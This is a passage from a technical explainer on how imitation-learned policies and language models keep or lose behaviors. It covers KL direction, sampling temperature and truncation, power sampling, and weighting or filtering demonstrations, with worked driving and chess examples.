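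The other small problem is a grid of nine squares with an undesirable square in the middle. The expert reaches the goal by more than one route. The policy with the lowest reverse KL goes right and follows one of the expert's routes, while the policy with the lowest forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence goes up, between the expert's routes. When Ke and colleagues trained policies by policy gradient instead of checking every policy, again only the reverse-KL version settled on a single route. These results are convincing for the case they cover, in which no available policy matches the expert.

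Ke and colleagues also compared their reverse-KL method with GAIL on six larger tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator with walking and reaching bodies. Reverse KL reached a higher reward on three (Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and did about as well on the other three. These results give little evidence about modes, because the expert in each task was a single policy trained with reinforcement learning, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that its demonstrations had one mode. Both methods also tended to get stuck during training. To get reliable results, Ke and colleagues mixed the task's true reward into the imitation signal with a weight of 0.2, so neither method learned from demonstrations alone.

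The advantage of reverse KL did not hold up well without that help. *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested both methods on a walking task, where the learned policies earned only 30–70% of the expert's reward. The paper's own method learns the divergence instead of fixing it in advance. A neural network, constrained to represent a valid f, finds the divergence under which the imitator and the expert look most different, and the policy then tries to reduce it. Policies trained this way earned 80–95% of the expert's reward on the same task. Here too the experts came from reinforcement learning, so the comparison measures how well each method uses its data, not how it treats several modes.

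The results of Ghasemipour and colleagues on the four-legged robot showed that AIRL and FAIRL beat cloning because they match the situations the expert reaches. Ghasemipour and colleagues had also considered another explanation, that mode-seeking divergences suit a learner that cares about the quality of each run more than about completeness. Their full comparison covered four simulated bodies, with 4, 16 and 32 demonstrations. The average rewards with 32 demonstrations, when each policy samples its actions from its own probabilities, were:

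| Task | Behavioral cloning (forward KL, actions only) | AIRL (reverse KL) | FAIRL (forward KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 302 | 7,061 | 7,522 |
| Ant | 94 | 4,406 | 5,442 |
| Walker | 578 | 4,284 | 4,764 |
| Hopper | 1,135 | 2,524 | 3,415 |

When the policies sampled their actions, FAIRL scored higher than AIRL in all twelve combinations of task and number of demonstrations, the opposite of what the mode-seeking explanation would suggest. When each policy took its most likely action, AIRL led in three of the twelve. Each setting had only three training runs, and Ghasemipour and colleagues say that with enough tuning either method can beat the other. Because the experts had a single mode, the results don't settle whether the mode-seeking explanation is right.

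### When the direction stops mattering

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters only when the imitator doesn't match the target distribution exactly. If the imitator in the Gaussian example could represent two bell curves, and training found the best solution, both would give it modes at −3 and +3.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, illustrate this by fitting the same kind of multi-peaked target in two ways. With a single Gaussian, reverse KL settles on one peak and forward KL spreads over all of them, as usually expected. With a categorical distribution, which has a separate probability for each of many small intervals, both reproduce the whole target within a few hundred training steps. GX-Chen and colleagues write that the usual expectation holds only if the imitator is too restricted to reach a KL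 of zero, and need not hold for flexible models such as large neural networks. Their main subject is the KL penalty in reward training, which raises separate questions.

There is some evidence of this in control tasks too. Ghasemipour and colleagues drew target distributions with several separate regions by hand, then used a reverse-KL method to train policies to visit them. In a simple task with a moving point, the policy matched complicated targets with several modes. They show this in pictures but don't measure how evenly the policy covered each region.

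Reaching the best solution can take much longer under reverse KL than under forward KL. Suppose an imitator of the drivers at the obstacle can represent any set of probabilities, but starts by passing left 99.7% of the time and doing each of the other three things 0.1% of the time. A neural network usually computes these probabilities from a score for each action, and training adjusts the scores. Under forward KL, the push on an action's score is p − q, which is 0.299 for passing right. Under reverse KL, the push is q times the difference between that action's reward ln(p/q) and the average reward, which comes to 0.006. This is 47 times weaker because the imitator almost never passes right, so the high reward for doing so has little effect. If the push is estimated from sampled actions, it is also noisy, since only about one sample in a thousand passes right. A training run that stops early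 would leave out three of the four behaviors, although the optimum includes all of them.

### Comparisons in language-model distillation

Distillation trains a smaller language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, so researchers can compute both directions of KL directly, without a classifier. The student is usually too small to copy the teacher exactly, which makes distillation a good setting for studying the effects of KL direction, though the student is imitating a model rather than people.

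According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), forward and reverse KL are equivalent only if the student has enough capacity and training finds the best solution, and these conditions rarely hold for language models with large vocabularies. Recent methods increasingly use reverse KL because it has given better results, which researchers commonly attribute to mode seeking. Forward KL can leave a small student's probabilities too spread out, according to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026).

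Reverse KL can stay low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on the less likely tokens. For example, if the teacher gives one token a probability of 90%, a student that always produces that token has a reverse KL of only 0.105 nats.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a result in favor of forward KL from distilling a model with 1.82 billion parameters into one with 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on text, the average of −ln q over the tokens that actually came next, was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. The forward-KL student therefore gave the actual next token a probability about a third higher on average. However, cross-entropy on text is forward KL plus a constant, so it favors a student that has learned to cover everything and doesn't show which student would write better answers.

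*Exploring and Enhancing the Transfer of Distribution in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) found that forward KL generally improves all tokens about equally, while reverse KL concentrates on the harder ones.

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that reverse KL's mode-seeking behavior gives the student lower entropy than the teacher only until the gap between the two becomes too large. The paper shows that as the teacher's distribution approaches uniform, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and raises the student's entropy. The centered Gaussian at ±2.5 is a similar case, because a restricted imitator gets the lowest reverse KL by spreading out. But the paper's experiments with large language models found no average increase in entropy under reverse KL, so the reversal may be uncommon in practice.

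### Why flexible cloned policies still lose modes

Behavioral cloning minimizes forward KL, so policies trained with it should cover every mode. Datres and colleagues studied why expressive policies often don't. They built four navigation tasks with 2 to 16 known routes. A policy that predicts a single path averaged the routes and failed every time, as expected from the single-Gaussian argument. They also tested two kinds of policy that can in principle represent many routes.

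One kind of policy uses a hidden code. During training, an encoder summarizes the recorded action in the code, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the code and the situation. When the policy is in use, there is no recorded action to encode, so it draws a random code from a standard distribution. To make these random codes resemble the ones the decoder was trained on, training penalizes codes that differ from the standard distribution. To identify which of 16 equally common routes a demonstrator took, the code must carry ln 16 ≈ 2.8 units of information. Datres and colleagues prove that the information in the code is at most a constant divided by the weight of the penalty, so under a heavy penalty the code can't identify the route. In their tests, the code lost its information about routes as the weight increased, and the success rate fell toward zero. They note that ACT, a popular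 robot-learning method, sets this weight to 10 by default, which they expect to produce policies with one mode. With a low weight, though, the random codes may fall where the decoder has had no training.

The other kind, which includes diffusion and flow-matching policies, turns random noise into an action through a continuous map. If some noise values lead to passing on the left and others to passing on the right, some range of values between them must lead to actions in between. A steeper map makes this range narrower. In one dimension, if the map's steepest slope is ten times the width of the gap between two equal modes, at least about 4% of samples land in the gap. Methods that make training more stable often keep the map smooth, so the policy either loses some modes or puts more samples between them.

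Datres and colleagues measured this trade-off on the four tasks. On the tasks with 2 and 4 routes, the flow-based policy learned steep maps and succeeded on 100% and 99% of attempts. On the two tasks with 16 routes, its maps were much less steep, and by their estimate about half of the noise between modes led to invalid paths. It covered 15 or all 16 of the routes, which is nearly perfect by mode count, but succeeded on only 47% and 41% of attempts.

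They also tested policies on a physical surgical robot that grasps tissue in either of two ways. The policy that predicts a single action averaged the two and never succeeded. A hidden-code policy with a different penalty collapsed to one way of grasping during training but still succeeded 85% of the time. This supports Ke and colleagues' view that one mode can be enough for a task. It also means that an imitator with only one mode may not have been trained with reverse KL.

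## Low-temperature and truncated sampling

An imitator can also lose behaviors after training, depending on how its user picks actions from the policy's probabilities. Sampling each action according to its probability reproduces what the policy learned. Users of language models commonly lower the temperature instead, which makes probable tokens more probable, or truncate the distribution, which removes improbable ones. Both methods favor common behavior, whether or not it is good.

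### Temperature

Temperature sampling replaces each probability p(a|s) with

q(a|s) = p(a|s)^(1/T) / Σ p(b|s)^(1/T), summed over the actions b.

Here p is the policy's learned probability distribution, which matches the human one in the driving examples. A temperature T of 1 leaves p unchanged, and a lower T shifts probability toward the more likely actions. For example, T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. In the limit as T approaches 0, the policy always takes its most probable action, which researchers call greedy decoding.

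| Temperature | Left | Right | Wait | Squeeze past | Roll through the stop sign | Stop fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copy) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 87.9% | 11.4% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 84% | 16% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At T = 0.5, squeezing past becomes about seven times rarer, but waiting for the road to clear also falls by more than half. Waiting is a good choice, and it declines only because few drivers make it. At the stop sign, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the rate of rolling through from 60% to 69%.

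*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows that greedy decoding and temperature sampling are exact solutions of one optimization problem, which trades the model's average score against a regularizer. If the score is ln p and the regularizer is entropy, the quantity to maximize is

(average of ln p over the imitator's actions) + T × H(q)

At T = 1 this objective is the negative reverse KL, so an exact copy maximizes it. Lowering T reduces the weight on entropy, so unlike reverse KL, it suppresses the less common modes even in a policy that has learned all of them perfectly.

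### Top-k and top-p

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable options, gives the rest zero probability and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable options whose combined probability reaches p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*.

At the obstacle, k = 3 and p = 0.95 both remove the reckless 5%. The remaining actions keep their ratios, so unlike at a low temperature, waiting does not become less likely. But truncation removes the rarest actions. If 15% of drivers squeezed past and 5% waited, the same settings would remove waiting and make squeezing past more likely. At the stop sign, these settings would change nothing, because there are only two options and neither is rare. A top-p of 0.6 or less would leave only rolling through.

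Holtzman and colleagues object to a fixed k because the number of reasonable next words varies. Many nouns could follow "She opened the", but almost nothing except "America" follows "the United States of". With k = 40, sampling excludes good nouns after the first phrase and admits dozens of bad words after the second. Top-p varies the number of options with the shape of the distribution.

### An exact copy cannot beat the best expert

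Sharpening can make an imitator better than everyone it learned from. To explain this, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first prove in *Transcendence* that an unsharpened imitator can't do so if all experts are equally likely to have supplied each recording.

Suppose there are k experts, and expert i takes action a in situation s with probability fᵢ(a|s). An exact copy then follows the average of their distributions:

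q(a|s) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(a|s), summed over the experts.

A policy's average reward R is a sum of rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards:

R(q) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ the highest R(fᵢ)

An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one expert does as well as the imitator.

The condition of equal weights matters. Suppose one chess player is strong in openings and another in endgames, and each supplies most of the recordings of the phase they play well. An exact copy then plays openings mostly like the first player and endgames mostly like the second, and it could beat both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unequal weights might allow this but don't analyze the case.

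### Sharpening as a majority vote

At a very low temperature, the imitator takes the action with the highest average probability across the experts, much like a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this greedy policy outperforms the best expert if and only if sampling at every sufficiently low temperature does. Their temperature formula exponentiates the probabilities directly instead of raising them to a power, but both approach greedy decoding as the temperature falls, which is all the proof requires.

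For example, suppose two players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and make one particular blunder the other 60%. If their blunders differ, the average distribution is 40% for the best move and 30% for each blunder, so greedy decoding always plays the best move, although both players usually blunder. If they make the same blunder, its average probability is 60%, and greedy decoding always blunders.

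Sharpening therefore helps only when different people, or the same person at different times, make different errors. It makes errors that most people share more common, as at the stop sign, and would do the same to a falsehood that most writers repeat.

Zhang and colleagues also consider experts who each know only part of the subject. Suppose each of five players knows the best of 20 possible moves in a different fifth of all positions and guesses at random in the rest. Each player makes the best move 24% of the time, and so does a model that copies the five exactly. Averaged over the players, the best move in every position has a probability of 24%, and each of the other 19 has 4%. Sampling from the model at T = 0.5 therefore picks the best move 65% of the time, and greedy decoding always picks it.

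### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three language models of 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a chess website. The players in the training games were rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

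Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it produced no legal move in five attempts. At T = 0.001 (almost greedy sampling), the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere, the paper gives about 1450 for the model trained on players up to 1000, which is still far above the rating of every player in its data.

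Zhang and colleagues also had Stockfish judge the moves that the model trained up to 1000 made at different temperatures:

| Temperature | Best move | One of the best three | One of the best five | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% | 40.0% |

The chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, with small gains in most positions and gains above 5 points in some. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model avoiding a few serious blunders per game. Low temperature may also have made illegal moves less frequent, which would improve the rating without improving the choice between legal moves.

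The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data had too little variety for voting to help. They suspect that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games, human moves did have lower entropy in datasets with a higher rating limit.

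This evidence is suggestive but weak. There are only three datasets, and the entropy measure mostly covers openings, since later positions rarely recur. The theory also depends on whether players share the same errors, which entropy doesn't measure. Alternatively, a small model playing without a board may have a ceiling near 1500 whatever games it learns from.

Zhang and colleagues found that low temperature also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They caution that their results show errors being averaged out and are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

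### Why the most probable text is poor text

In chess, one move is often clearly best, but a story can continue well in many ways. Holtzman and colleagues tested how sampling methods affect open-ended text by having GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. They measured how often a passage ended by repeating a phrase at least three times, as well as perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −ln q over the tokens. A perplexity of 12 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

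| Method | Perplexity | Passages stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with T = 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| T = 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |
| Unchanged probabilities | 22.7 | 0.2% |

Beam search looks for the most probable text by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the best, 16 in this test. Like greedy decoding, it produced text that was far more predictable than human writing and often repeated itself in a loop.

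Part of the reason is that the most probable sequence can be very unlike a typical one. If a driver meets 20 obstacles and chooses independently each time with the usual percentages, the most probable run is passing on the left all 20 times, but its probability is only about one in a million. A typical run contains around ten passes on the left, six on the right, three waits and one squeeze. Each such run is much less probable than 20 lefts, but there are so many that almost all drivers produce one. Human text is similar. Holtzman and colleagues found that it regularly includes less probable but more informative words, and they conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

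GPT-2 also became more likely to repeat a phrase with each repetition, so a method that always takes the most probable token can't leave the loop. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces much of the problem to the training data, finding that the proportion of repetitive words in it strongly affects how repetitive the output becomes.

Sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities didn't produce human-like text either. The passages had a perplexity of 22.7, almost twice that of human text, and were often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together get too much probability. If the tail produces one bad token in a hundred, 87% of 200-token passages contain at least one, and the model has to continue from it. Truncation removed some rare things humans really write, but it helped because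 it also removed errors the model had introduced.

Holtzman and colleagues also used a score that combines human judgments with the model's probabilities to reward both quality and variety. Top-p at 0.95 scored highest (0.97), ahead of T = 0.9 (0.79) and unchanged probabilities (0.67), but the 0.97 is for a softened version of top-p. Truncated methods at first scored almost zero because they give no probability to most tokens, including many that humans use, so Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10% of the original distribution back in before scoring them.

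### Sharpening each token or the whole text

Temperature normally acts on one token at a time, but the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole texts. It raises each text's probability to a power α above 1 and rescales, where α corresponds to 1/T. The two methods can give opposite results.

Suppose that at another obstacle, 40% of drivers pass on the left and all of them return to their lane at once. The other 60% pass on the right, and half of them return at once while half stay out for a while. With α = 2, or T = 0.5, the results are:

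| Whole maneuver | Human drivers | Sharpening each decision | Sharpening whole maneuvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, return at once | 40% | 30.8% | 47.1% |
| Right, return at once | 30% | 34.6% | 26.5% |
| Right, stay out | 30% | 34.6% | 26.5% |

Sharpening each decision favors the right side, because more drivers choose it, and makes the most common maneuver the least common. Sharpening whole maneuvers favors the left, because the drivers who choose it all do the same thing afterward. Karan and Du (2025) explain the general reason in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Token-level sharpening adds up the probabilities of all continuations and then raises the sum to the power α, while sequence-level sharpening raises each continuation's probability to the power α and then adds them up. Sequence-level sharpening therefore penalizes a choice that people follow up in many different ways. Whether this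 penalty is desirable depends on how the continuations differ. It makes little sense if returning at once and staying out are equally good versions of the same maneuver.

The same distinction applies to truncation. Top-k and top-p usually rescale the probabilities after every token, which changes the ratios between the probabilities of whole texts. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares them with versions that remove the same texts but rescale only once, over all the remaining texts, which preserves those ratios. The comparison used open Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most settings, the versions that preserve the ratios produced text less similar to human writing.

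Rescaling after each token divides a text's probability by the share of probability that truncation kept at each step. That share is smaller where many next words are plausible, so rescaling favors texts with varied contexts over repetitive ones. Consistent with this, Gareev and colleagues found that token-level rescaling gave longer and less repetitive text.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

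Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a language model, by making it concentrate on answers that it already considered likely. If so, sampling from the base model's power distribution should give similar gains without any training. Computing the distribution exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it as follows:

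1. The model extends the answer by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at T = 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the answer so far and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It accepts or rejects the new version at random. The chance of acceptance rises with the new version's probability to the power α, with a correction for how likely the model was to write each version.
4. After ten such rewrites, it moves on to the next block.

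They used α = 4 and compared the results with those of GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). All scores use a single answer per problem.

| Model and test | Base model | Token temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
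| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics, which GRPO had trained on, and did better on programming. But ordinary low-temperature sampling provided most of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it provided 19 of the 25 points, and power sampling used almost nine times as many tokens to add the other six. Power sampling's large advantage over GRPO on Phi-3.5-mini is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely changed that model's mathematics score and made its programming worse.

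*Power-SMC* (2026) uses a faster sampler that works on many partial answers in parallel. It repeatedly weights them by how well they fit the power distribution and copies the ones with high weights. It was about as accurate as Karan and Du's method and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

However, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that neither sampler gets close to the power distribution in practice. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 partial answers, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight answers still counted. By the end, the 64 answers had only six distinct beginnings. They also tested a much simpler method that, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable of 16 partial answers. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.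 Most of the gain thus seems to come from searching for probable answers, with little from matching the exact distribution.

Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the true power distribution to see how it would behave. Qwen2.5-7B began giving answers that were far too short. Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so a short text usually has a higher probability than a long one. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 100-token answer is about 38,000 times as probable as a particular 200-token answer. Raising both probabilities to the power α = 4 increases that ratio to about 2 × 10¹⁸. A base model still writes long answers because there are so many more of them, but sharpening the distribution over whole texts outweighs their greater number. The version of Qwen2.5-7B already trained as an assistant kept its answers to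 a reasonable length, and with that model the method scored 78.4% on MATH500, higher than all the others. On Phi-3.5-mini it did worse than Power-SMC.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared sharpening with rewarding correct answers, using the same reinforcement-learning procedure for both. The sharpening reward was the base model's own log probability for the answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct peaked at 63.5% on MATH500 during sharpening but ended at 19.6%. When Mittal and colleagues excluded the end-of-answer token from the probability and fixed the answer length, the final score was 60.0%, so the reward's bias toward short answers caused most of the collapse. Training on correctness reached 66.9% and stayed stable.

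On harder competition problems, power sampling and beam search did worse than ordinary sampling with a 4-billion-parameter model, while training on correctness still helped. This fits the voting argument, because sharpening can only raise the probability of answers that are already likely, and on hard problems those answers are more often wrong. This difference between sharpening and training also counts against the view that reinforcement learning only sharpens. These comparisons used models with at most 7 billion parameters, so the results could differ for much larger ones.

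*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) had more success training models toward the power distribution. Its method raised single-answer accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23 points. It also added 4.4 points to a model that reinforcement learning had already trained on correct answers, which lowering the temperature did not improve. The trained models reached a power of only 1.19 to 2.02, which may be why they did not collapse. Talwar and colleagues similarly found that, at large k, mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, while stronger sharpening lowered it.

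### Sharpening can spoil a vote between answers

A common way to use a language model is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts beforehand can make this method less accurate, even if it makes each individual answer more likely to be correct.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, explain this with a case like the following. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer through three different solutions, each with 15% probability, and a wrong answer through a single solution with 30% probability. The remaining 25% is spread thinly over many other answers. The correct answer wins a vote by 45% to 30%. Setting α = 4 raises each probability to the fourth power before the vote, and the wrong answer then gets about 84%.

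Across three models and three tests, power sampling with α = 4 lowered the accuracy of an eight-answer vote in seven of nine cases, by up to 18.5 points. It often raised the probability of a correct answer, but it raised the probability of the most likely wrong answer more. Yang and colleagues point out that pass@k can't detect this. For a single problem, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − C)ᵏ, where C is the total probability of all correct solutions. It doesn't depend on how many different solutions make up C.

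They also found that the same α has very different effects on different problems. If two solutions differ by 1 in log probability, α = 4 multiplies the ratio between them by e³, or about 20. If they differ by 10, it multiplies the ratio by e³⁰, or about 10¹³, leaving the less probable solution with almost no weight. Their alternative weights each solution by its rank among the solutions to the same problem and stops increasing the weight near the top. With the same number of sampled answers, this reversed the losses and did better than an ordinary vote.

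## Filtering and weighting demonstrations by quality

Filtering demonstrations can favor good behavior that is rare, whereas sharpening can only favor common behavior. A person or program scores the demonstrations and discards the poor ones. The imitator then learns from the rest by ordinary maximum likelihood, so it still covers all the behavior that remains.

### How weights change the target

Give each recorded action a weight w(a,s), which is 1 to keep it, 0 to drop it, or any other positive number. Training then maximizes

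Σ p(a|s) w(a,s) ln q(a|s), summed over the actions.

Let Z be the sum of p(a|s) w(a,s) over the actions, and let p′(a|s) = p(a|s) w(a,s) / Z. By the same steps that turned maximum likelihood into forward KL, the weighted log-likelihood at state s equals −Z × [H(p′) + KL(p′ || q)]. The best policy is therefore q = p′, and leaving out a behavior that p′ contains is penalized as heavily as before. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses filtering in this form, with a weight of 1 for recordings whose outcome reaches a threshold and 0 for the others.

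Giving zero weight to demonstrations of squeezing past the obstacle removes the reckless drivers and leaves the other three actions in their original proportions. Filtering out the drivers who roll through the stop sign produces an imitator that always stops, although most drivers don't.

Exponential weighting is a softer method that gives each action the weight w = exp(r/β), where r is the action's reward. A smaller β makes the reward count for more. If safe actions have r = 1, unsafe ones have r = 0, and β = 0.5, a safe action gets a weight of e² ≈ 7.4 and an unsafe one gets 1.

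| Weighting | Left | Right | Wait | Squeeze past | Stop fully at the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 40% |
| β = 1 | 51.6% | 31.0% | 15.5% | 1.9% | 64% |
| β = 0.5 | 52.3% | 31.4% | 15.7% | 0.7% | 83% |
| β = 0.25 | 52.6% | 31.5% | 15.8% | 0.1% | 97% |
| Filter | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0% | 100% |

Weighting with β = 0.5 makes squeezing past as rare as sampling at T = 0.5 does, but it preserves waiting. Reward training with a reverse-KL penalty has an optimum of the same exponential form, with the reference policy in place of the human distribution.

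Waiting stays in the target because every safe action has the same reward. If a grader gives waiting a reward of 0.9 because it is slower, its weight relative to passing falls by 18% at β = 0.5 and by more than 99% at β = 0.02. With a finely graded reward and a small β, the target has only one mode, so even an imitator that covers it perfectly will take only the action the grader scores highest.

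### Scoring whole runs or single decisions

Datasets of robot movements and games usually include each run's return, the total reward collected. Percentile cloning imitates only the runs with the highest returns, such as the top 10%. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes it as a common baseline whose result is limited by the best performance in the dataset.

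Filtering by a score for the whole run can discard many good decisions. If each run has 20 independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of being reckless, keeping only the runs without a reckless decision discards 64% of the data, and 92% of the discarded decisions were fine. Filtering individual decisions would discard only 5%, but someone has to judge every decision.

Scoring demonstrations by outcome also rewards luck. Suppose 5% of recordings show someone recklessly squeezing past, which causes a collision once in 100 times. Removing every recording that ends in a collision lowers the reckless share only to 4.95%.

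Return depends on the situation as well as on the action. A careful driver in heavy traffic may get a return of 0.4 where the average is 0.2, and a careless driver on an empty road may get 0.9 where the average is 1. Exponential weighting uses exp(R/β), where R is the return. With β = 0.5, it gives the careful driver a weight of 2.2 and the careless one 6.0. Advantage-weighted cloning uses exp((R − V)/β), where V is the expected return in that situation, and the weights become 1.5 and 0.8. V is the same for every action in a situation, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized, and the target stays the same. Subtracting V changes only how much each situation counts in training, which matters when the model or the dataset is small.

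Soft weights also keep more data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared them with a filter that keeps the top 10% of trajectories, on simulated walking tasks with ten training runs per setting. The policies also took a desired return as an input. Combined with a regularizer that makes the policy more conservative, soft weighting had nine wins and filtering had five. Both methods shift the data toward good trajectories, but the paper attributes the filter's weaker results to the much higher variance caused by removing low-return trajectories completely.

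### Selecting among the imitator's own samples

Best-of-n selection leaves the trained model unchanged. It samples n answers from the model and gives the user the one that a scoring function rates highest. With n = 4, a model that copied the drivers exactly would stop fully at the sign 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). It would squeeze past the obstacle only if all four samples did, which happens about six times in a million.

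If the score only separates safe from unsafe actions and ties are broken at random, passing left, passing right and waiting keep their proportions. But if passing left scores even slightly higher than the other two, best-of-four selection chooses it 94% of the time, because only the ranking matters.

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any answer by at most n, so it rarely helps when the model almost never produces a good one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training from human preferences, reports that best-of-n performed well as a baseline but calls it impractical even for moderate n, because every query requires n answers.

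Filter-then-fit loops pay this cost during training instead. STaR, which trains models to reason, and RAFT, which uses a learned reward, follow roughly these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. A checker or reward model scores them, and the training program keeps the good ones.
3. The model trains on the kept answers by maximum likelihood.
4. The new model writes the next set of answers.

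GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the filter in these methods approximates a target distribution concentrated on high-reward answers, and that training then moves the model toward that target by minimizing forward KL. Each round therefore favors covering the answers that passed the filter.

Over several rounds, though, small differences in acceptance rates compound. Suppose the checker accepts every pass on the left but mistakenly rejects one in ten waits. After ten rounds, even if each model fits its filtered samples perfectly, the ratio of waiting to passing left falls to 35% of its original value (0.9¹⁰). A rare good answer can also be missing from the samples by chance, and the next model then has no example of it to learn from.

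### Keeping poor data and labeling it

One can also train on all the demonstrations, each labeled with its quality, and give the model the label "good" when using it. At the obstacle, such a model would drive exactly like a filtered imitator when given "good" and would always squeeze past when given "bad". With unlimited data, filtering and labeling with "good" produce the same behavior, so any advantage of labeling comes from what the model learns from the poor demonstrations.

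Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) call this method conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of text or Python code. The models learned to avoid toxic language, personal information, or violations of Python's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of text or line of code, and a "good" or "bad" marker was placed before it based on its score. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker.

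The models' text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering out the worst documents was the best or second-best method for reducing unwanted content on all three tasks. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted training reduced it only slightly and made the models less capable. The two methods that worked best also somewhat reduced the variety of words in the models' text, but no method caused that variety to collapse.

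The evidence on capability is less clear. Korbak and colleagues measured the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, to each model they trained, and filtering did worst on two of the three tasks. GPT-3 imitates web text, including the bad parts, so this forward KL penalizes a filtered model for omitting what the filter was meant to remove. They acknowledge that the measure favors models trained like GPT-3. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering was the only selection method that matched standard training when the models had 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did better on a reading test, where it slightly exceeded standard training.

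The comparison isn't quite fair either because, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) acknowledges, the filter scored whole documents while conditional training scored smaller pieces. A filter that removed single sentences might have lost less.

When the labels are introduced also matters. For personal information, a model that saw labels throughout training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were present only in the second half of training and 0.0023 when they were present only in the last tenth. None of the models was safe against an adversary. Every method's scores kept rising over ten rounds of searching for prompts that provoke bad answers.

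In control tasks, the quality label is usually a number. Decision Transformer, a widely used method, predicts each action from the recent history and a target return, which the user sets high. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the target can require considerable extra tuning when the achievable return is unknown.

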